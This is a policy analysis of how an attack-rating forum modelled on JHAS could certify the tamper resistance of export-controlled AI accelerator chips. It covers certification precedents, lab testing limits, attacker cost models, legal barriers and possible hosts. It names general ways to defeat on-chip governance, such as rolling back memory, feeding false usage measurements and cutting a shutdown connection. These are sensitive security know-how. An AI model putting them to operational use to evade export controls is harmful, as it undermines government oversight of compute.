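TEE.fail showed that accelerator vendors decide separately which physical attacks matter, with no common scale for rating them. A forum like JHAS could tell vendors and laboratories about attacks early, settle how difficult each one is, and give regulators a certificate they can use. Whether that would make governed chips much harder to defeat depends on six premises:

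- Several vendors share an interest in knowing about attacks.
- Laboratories can test the most advanced chips and their packages.
- A required certificate gives everyone a reason to take part.
- Members can keep what they learn from a state.
- The secrets last longer than a generation of chips.
- The rating scale can distinguish a state from a weaker attacker.

### The nearest precedent: security blocks in phone processors

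Phone processors are systems-on-chip, which combine many functions on one piece of silicon. Some contain a separate security block that does the work of a smartcard chip. eeNews Europe's *SoC security element receives ISO/IEC 15408 security certificate* reports that BSI certified the first such block in a mobile processor at AVA_VAN.5 and considered its security comparable to a smartcard's.

Early evaluations used the requirements for smartcard chips plus extra ones for each product. The industry had no common protection profile, a template of security requirements for one type of product. Eurosmart (2023) called this lack a "major adoption barrier" and set up a working group of developers, laboratories and certification bodies to write one. DIGITIMES's *Eurosmart PP0117 protection profile*, an article that also promotes Winbond's memory chips, adds that the group worked with JHAS on the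 threats. So JHAS has already helped to extend smartcard methods to larger chips.

The first edition of the profile, BSI-CC-PP-0117, dates from February 2022. BSI certified the second edition, which requires AVA_VAN.5, in December 2023 for ten years, according to its *Secure Sub-System in System-on-Chip (3S in SoC), Version 1.8* (2023).

Eurosmart's *Secure Sub-System in System-on-Chip (3S in SoC) Protection Profile* covers one fixed block with its own processor, isolated from the rest of the chip. A company can reuse the block in another chip if the interfaces, production sites and manufacturing process stay the same. An accelerator vendor that moves to a newer process for each generation would lose much of this benefit. The profile also doesn't cover security functions spread across a chip, so a vendor with that design would have to write additional requirements.

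Two of the uses the profile lists would suit a governed chip: storing keys and acting as a root of trust (the fixed code and keys from which a device checks its other software). The profile also covers an attacker who copies external memory and later writes the old copy back. On a governed chip, this attack could restore a lower usage count or a licence that the issuer has since revoked.

How much a certified block would help depends on the mechanism.

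| Mechanism | What the block could protect | What remains outside it |
|---|---|---|
| Location check | The key and the reply to the server | The network connection |
| Usage reports | The signing key and stored totals | The circuits that measure the chip's work |
| Expiring licence | The licence check and its stored state | The circuits that slow or stop the chip |

The profile fits location checks best, because if the block is on the same silicon as the accelerator, the owner can't easily leave it near the server and move the rest. An attacker could falsify usage reports without tampering with the block, by feeding it false measurements, or get around an expiring licence by cutting the connection through which the block stops the chip. A certificate for the block alone would not cover either attack.

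The profile has had little visible use. The closest certificate is for Arm's CryptoIsland-300P, a design for a security block that other companies can build into their chips. Cater and Mujal (2022), in *Certification Report Arm Integrated Secure Element CryptoIsland-300P, version 1.0*, write that the certificate is meant to support later evaluations under PP-0117. The laboratory spent 28 weeks on tests and found no exploitable vulnerability. It tested the block inside a trial chip with a different type of memory from the certified design. Any company that uses the block must pass a further evaluation before claiming AVA_VAN.5 for its own chip.

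Qualcomm helped to write PP-0117 but has kept using the older profile for smartcard chips. Mujal (2026) reports in *Certification Report Qualcomm Secure Processor Unit SPU300* that it did so for the security block in its Snapdragon 8 Gen 5 phone processor. sec-certs' *Secure Sub-System in System-on-Chip (3S in SoC)* lists no references to the second edition of PP-0117, but this is weak evidence that nobody has used it, because part of the site's automatic processing failed. Accelerators also aren't among the intended products; Eurosmart (2024) mentions smartphones, other connected devices and cars.

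### What laboratories can test

The Qualcomm certificate is the best evidence that laboratories can evaluate a modern chip. The Dutch laboratory Riscure spent 40.4 weeks testing the security block, and TrustCB certified it at AVA_VAN.5. High-end phone processors use manufacturing processes about as advanced as those for AI accelerators, so small transistors alone don't prevent an evaluation.

Neither certificate shows much about invasive attacks, however. Riscure devoted 45% of its attack effort to fault injection and 54% to side channels, according to Mujal. For the Arm block, 27% of the effort went to fault injection, 64% to side channels and 9% to software. Neither report lists any time for probing or altering the circuit. The laboratories may have ruled out such attacks by analysis or counted some of the work under another heading. But neither report indicates that anyone tried to reach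 the wires of an advanced chip with an ion beam, an attack that a smuggler with months of undisturbed access could attempt.

An accelerator would also be harder to open. Its package typically holds one or more large chips and several stacks of memory on a shared base, and laboratories have less experience with removing complicated packages than with fault or side-channel attacks. Ruined samples would be expensive too. At an assumed price of $30,000 per accelerator, 30 samples would cost $900,000 and 100 would cost $3 million.

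A laboratory could save money by practising on a cheap chip that contains the same security block, much as Arm's laboratory used a trial chip. It would then need finished accelerators only for the last steps. But it would do the least testing on the package and the connections to the rest of the accelerator, which are the parts that differ most from a smartcard.

The premise holds for the security block, at least for fault injection and side-channel attacks. To find out whether it also holds for invasive attacks on a complete accelerator, someone would have to pay a laboratory to attempt them.

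### Whether vendors would take part

Eurosmart's *Secure Sub-System in System-on-Chip (3S in SoC) Protection Profile* (2022) lists 17 organisations that developed the first edition, including laboratories, a certification body, and competing chip makers such as Infineon, NXP, STMicroelectronics and Samsung. NVIDIA is not on the list, but Xilinx is, and AMD finished buying Xilinx two weeks before the profile's date, so AMD may have some people who know the process.

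In JHAS, a vendor whose chip resists an attack has a reason to argue for a strict rating that hurts its rivals. NVIDIA's dominance would weaken this check in a forum on accelerators, because NVIDIA could have much of the expertise and make most of the affected chips. Smaller vendors might still challenge it, but laboratories would be reluctant to offend their largest customer.

Vendors do share some risks. NVIDIA and AMD use the same main chip manufacturer and buy memory from the same few companies. An attack on a common type of package, or on a security block that several vendors license, would concern all of them. Such attacks would be good first subjects for a forum.

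An accelerator vendor's interest in preventing attacks is much less certain than that of a smartcard maker, which risks losing customers if criminals clone its cards. The accelerator vendor has already been paid for a chip that ends up with a smuggler, and broken controls may even increase its sales. It loses money only if a government punishes it or tightens the export rules. Without that threat, it could reasonably prefer not to know how easily an owner can extract a key.

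Requiring a certificate could provide the missing motive, as it does for smartcards, where governments and card organisations demand one. DIGITIMES reports more than 250 product certifications under the older profile for smartcard chips. But banks want their cards to be secure, while many buyers of accelerators would rather have no location check, so the demand for certified AI chips would have to come from governments.

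The Chip Security Act wouldn't necessarily require certification, since the July 2025 draft would also accept audits. A government could instead reward certification, for example by inspecting certified chips less often or approving their export sooner. This seems better than requiring certification immediately. If the law banned uncertified exports before laboratories had enough experience, vendors and officials would both be under pressure to accept lenient ratings.

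### How long the secrets would last

Keeping attack methods from a determined state is difficult even for the smartcard community, and it would be harder for an AI chip forum. A state that can't buy the best accelerators has a strong reason to recruit an insider. Many more people would also have part of the useful information, because designing an accelerator involves the vendor, the chip manufacturer, memory makers and packaging companies. A forum should assume that its main adversary will eventually get its catalogue of attacks.

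Secrecy might still last long enough to be useful. Passports stay in use for ten years, but vendors release a new generation of accelerators every year or two. With a lead of two or three years, members could build a defence into the next generation before the attack became widely known. Older chips would remain exposed, though they would matter less as newer ones became much faster. Secrecy would help less against a country that can't get the newer chips, because the old ones keep their value there.

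The forum would also have to work faster than JHAS appears to. Riscure's evaluation in January 2026 used the May 2022 edition of the restricted catalogue, which is older than NVIDIA's Blackwell and Vera Rubin generations. Mujal mentions that the laboratory also considered "applicable attack papers" with ratings. These could be published articles, or documents that JHAS circulates between editions. If JHAS does circulate them, a forum on accelerators should do the same, because a catalogue revised every four years would miss entire generations of chips.

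### What one successful attack is worth

Smugglers and states can spread the cost of an attack over many chips. Suppose that developing the first successful attack costs $20 million, that evading the controls is worth $20,000 per chip, and that the attacker has 10,000 chips. These are assumptions to show how the calculation works, not estimates. The attacker's gain is then

number of chips × (value per chip − cost per further chip) − cost of the first break.

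The cost per further chip includes labour, machine time and ruined chips. The last column gives the score on the smartcard scale, again with assumed levels.

| Design | Cost per further chip | Total cost | Attacker's gain | Chips needed to break even | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One break opens every chip | $100 | $21 million | $179 million | About 1,000 | 22 |
| Separate attacks, easy to repeat | $5,000 | $70 million | $130 million | About 1,300 | 31 |
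| Separate attacks, hard to repeat | $30,000 | $320 million | −$120 million | Never | 38 |

If one break opens every chip, making it harder barely helps. Doubling its cost to $40 million still leaves the attacker with $159 million. A smuggler with only 500 chips wouldn't develop the attack alone, but might buy it from someone who already had it.

Giving each chip its own key removes the most dangerous case, but doesn't help much if extracting each key is cheap. With 10,000 chips, the attack becomes unprofitable only if extracting the key from each additional chip costs more than $18,000. The cost of ruined chips can make up much of that amount. If an accelerator costs $30,000 and the attack destroys half the chips it is used on, the attacker loses $30,000 in ruined chips for each success, which alone makes the attack unprofitable.

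Individual keys also limit the damage only if breaking one device doesn't make the others easier to break, as O'Donoghue warned. For example, a laser attack on one accelerator might reveal a software flaw that all of them share. The design would then belong in the first row of the table instead of the last, even though every chip still had its own key.

Time limits the attacker as well. If each chip occupies a machine for two days, 20 machines need 1,000 days to process 10,000 chips. By then, vendors would have released at least one new generation of chips.

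A state may not care about profit. If it valued each unrestricted chip at $50,000 because it had no other source, attacking even the design where the attack is hard to repeat would leave it $180 million ahead. A government could therefore still find a design worth attacking even if it deters smugglers.

### Where the 31-point threshold stops helping

All three scores assume that the first break takes more than four months (6 points), experts in several fields (7), between 30 and 100 samples (2) and several bespoke machines (7). Using public information and no open samples adds no points, so identification scores 22. The easily repeated attack then takes a proficient person (2) less than a day (3) with specialised equipment (4), which adds 9. The attack that is hard to repeat takes an expert (4) up to a week (4) with several bespoke machines (8), which adds 16.

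The scale handles the first design well. If the chips share a secret, exploitation earns no points under the guide, so the design fails by nine points even though the attack costs $20 million. The rule on shared secrets would be well worth copying.

The scale is much less useful for the other two designs. Both pass at AVA_VAN.5 and get the same certificate, but one leaves the attacker with $130 million and the other with a large loss. The scale has no band above 31, so a vendor gets no credit for adding more resistance beyond that.

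Its highest levels also stop well short of what a state can spend. A €250,000 tool and a €20 million tool both count as bespoke, and six months and two years of development both earn 6 points for identification. The scale was made for smartcards, where these limits do little harm because few criminals could pay for such an attack. A state could pay for one, and a regulator would want to know whether it cost $2 million or $200 million.

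Adding another band would help only a little unless the levels changed too. It would be more useful for laboratories to report three ranges along with the score: the cost of the first break, the cost of each further chip, and the number of chips an attacker could process in a month. Laboratories aren't used to estimating these, and the results would be rough, but they would still let an official compare the cost of an attack with the value of the chips, which the present score doesn't allow.

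### Legal limits on sharing

Competition law restricts what rival companies may discuss. Eurosmart (2022) bans its members from exchanging prices, customer lists, business plans and "any other information of a confidential nature". Read literally, this ban would forbid much of what happens in an attack forum. But the rulebook lists JHAS separately, as a group that the JIWG coordinates and Eurosmart supports, so JHAS may have different rules.

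Some of Eurosmart's precautions would suit a forum on AI accelerators. Eurosmart's members receive an agenda in advance and keep to it. They must take comprehensive minutes, and they may not hold side discussions unless the secretariat or the committee's director is present. The forum could also discuss attacks on theoretical designs, as JHAS did in its public examples, so that vendors don't reveal unreleased products.

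Vendors should be fairly safe agreeing on how difficult an attack is. Agreeing on when they will all introduce a defence is riskier, because it might amount to agreeing not to compete on security. In 2021 the European Commission fined BMW and Volkswagen for a comparable agreement among car makers not to compete on cleaning diesel exhaust better than the law required. A public authority should therefore set the dates from which an attack counts, after consulting the vendors.

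Export controls are a bigger obstacle to sharing attack methods for accelerators than for smartcards. Under American rules, giving controlled technical information to a foreign citizen inside the United States can count as an export to that person's country. The controls may cover the design details that explain why an attack works on a particular accelerator, even if they don't cover a general description of the attack. An American vendor could need a licence to discuss those details with a Dutch laboratory, or with one of that laboratory's Chinese employees.

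The same rules generally exempt published information. A researcher can therefore publish an attack with fewer formalities than a vendor would face when discussing it privately with a small group of foreign experts. Without a general licence or exemption, members of a closed international forum would share very little.

### Four possible hosts

| | European group, extended | Vendor and laboratory consortium | Classified programme | Joint body of rival states |
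|---|---|---|---|---|
| Membership | Present members plus accelerator vendors | Vendors and laboratories that accept the rules | Cleared officials, contractors and some vendor staff | Officials and experts from each side |
| Risk of leaks | High, with many organisations in several countries | High, with little state vetting | Lowest, but the agency may want to use the attacks | The likely attacker is a member |
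| Competition law | Manageable if authorities approve ratings | Greatest concern, since rivals decide together | Small, since vendors need not meet | Small between states, but vendors still need rules |
| Export controls | Licences to share American designs | Licences that depend on each member's country | Few problems at home, more with allies | A special legal exception |
| Power to fix or withdraw chips | European certificates only | Contracts and expulsion | Export bans and orders to vendors | Whatever the agreement provides |

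An extended European group would start with experienced laboratories, a tested rating method and certification bodies that don't sell chips. American companies already take part in European certification, as Qualcomm's work on PP-0117 shows. NVIDIA would probably have to certify a product under the EUCC to join the new association, and that requirement would at least test how serious the company was.

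The difficulty is political. The US government decides which American accelerators companies may export, and it might not let a European association judge whether those chips are secure enough. European laboratories can also have Chinese chip makers as customers, which is normal for smartcards, but American officials would probably object to it for AI chips. If the group found a serious flaw, a European certification body could withdraw the chip's certificate but could not stop exports from the United States.

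**A consortium** would be quicker to set up and could write rules for accelerators. GlobalPlatform's expert group is a possible model, but it accepts members from any country. A consortium that protects export controls would presumably have to exclude some countries. Other customers might then think it serves American policy and distrust its certificates.

ENISA's *Information Sharing and Analysis Centres (ISACs)*, a 2017 study based partly on interviews, recommends a code of conduct and agreement on when members must share information. JHAS members have no publicly known duty to share. Such a duty would be essential for accelerators, because vendors have little to gain from volunteering bad news. The rules could, for instance, require members to report within a week if they extract a key from a chip on sale. A consortium could enforce this only by expelling members, which would matter little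 to a dominant vendor unless it needed the certificate.

The European study found that such centres are mostly industry-driven but expect governments to help with expertise and administration. The same arrangement could work for a consortium if officials attended the meetings and had the final say on ratings.

A classified programme would be the best place to study attacks that only a state can afford. Intelligence agencies have the equipment and may know what their rivals can do. The government could also act directly on the results by refusing export licences or ordering inspections.

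Vendors would find it harder to learn from classified testing by a government agency. Many chip designers are foreign citizens who couldn't get a security clearance, so the people who need to repair a chip might hear only that it had failed. Allied governments and customers would have to trust the results without being able to check them. The agency might also want to keep an attack secret for use against a foreign power's chips. The United States has a formal process for deciding whether to disclose software and hardware flaws or keep them secret, but the individual decisions are mostly secret, so a vendor could never be sure that it had been told everything.

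**A joint body** would make sense only if rival states had agreed to limit their use of AI chips and wanted to check each other's compliance. This is the most difficult case because each government would host chips that the other wanted to monitor. Each would want the other's chips to resist attack but might want to be able to break its own. A shared catalogue of attacks would then give the likely attacker working methods.

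Sharing only the results doesn't solve the problem. If each side attacked sample chips in secret and reported only whether it succeeded, a report of failure would mean little, because a government that had found a working attack could hide it and use it later. A report of success without details wouldn't be much more credible, since the other side could suspect a bluff meant to force an expensive redesign.

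The two sides could safely share some things:

- design rules that don't reveal a new attack, such as a separate key for every chip
- old attacks that every chip under the agreement already resists
- the right to choose chips at random from a production batch and take them apart

Random selection seems the most promising of these. It would let each side look for hidden functions or weak protection using secret methods, without disclosing them to the other side. It wouldn't reveal an attack that only the host country knows. The agreement would therefore still need inspections, and shouldn't depend entirely on chips that one side can study in private for years.

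### Fixing or withdrawing a broken chip

Any host would have to consider what happens after a successful attack. Accelerators are easier to update than smartcards, so a vendor could repair many software flaws, but a smuggler would refuse an update that restored the controls. A trusted server could then reject replies from chips with old firmware, unless the attacker had already stolen the key that proves which firmware is running.

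A flaw in the silicon would be much worse, because replacing 10,000 accelerators at the assumed price of $30,000 each would cost $300 million. The vendor would have a strong incentive to argue that the attack was too difficult to matter, so whoever decides on a recall should not depend on a rating that the vendor helped to set. A government could limit the cost by stopping new exports of the affected model and inspecting the chips already abroad, instead of recalling them all.

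This favours dividing the work. A European group or a consortium could rate attacks and spread knowledge of defences, while the government that controls exports would decide what to do about broken chips. That government could also test for state-level attacks in secret and tell vendors about the weaknesses it was willing to disclose. The arrangement would be awkward, and information would flow mostly in one direction, but it would leave export decisions to the people who can enforce them.

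### Public tests and bounties

Governments or vendors could also invite outsiders to attack the chips and pay them for what they find. Outside researchers discovered both EUCLEAK and the TEE.fail attacks in systems that experts had long worked on, so there is good reason to expect useful results. A public test would also avoid some of the legal trouble, since the findings would be open to everyone.

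Money alone would attract only some of the people who could break a governed chip. In the example where one break works on every chip, the attack was worth $179 million to its owner. A $1 million bounty wouldn't tempt a state or a large smuggling operation, but it might well tempt academics and small security companies, who want to publish and can't legally sell to smugglers. An unclaimed bounty would therefore be weak evidence that the chip was secure, because the most capable attackers wouldn't have tried for it.

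Outsiders would also need chips they could destroy while testing attacks. Fifty accelerators would cost $1.5 million at the assumed price, far more than most universities could spend on one project. A vendor could provide rejected chips whose security functions still work, or put the security block on a small test chip and give away hundreds of them. Japan's practice chip for smartcard attacks is a useful precedent.

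The best time for a public test is before mass production. An attack published at that point helps the vendor correct the design and gives smugglers nothing they can use on existing chips, unless an earlier generation has the same flaw. Once thousands of chips are abroad, publication is more dangerous, and researchers should report privately first. A closed forum would be useful then, because its members could quickly find out which other vendors' chips had the same weakness.

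Public tests could replace a closed forum for a design that is open anyway, such as the proposed guarantee processor. They are a poor substitute where an attack needs confidential design files or a machine that costs millions. Even there, a bounty would give the forum a regular check by people who don't depend on vendors for work, which JHAS mostly lacks. If outsiders kept winning prizes for attacks that members had rated impractical, a regulator would have good reason to stop trusting the ratings.
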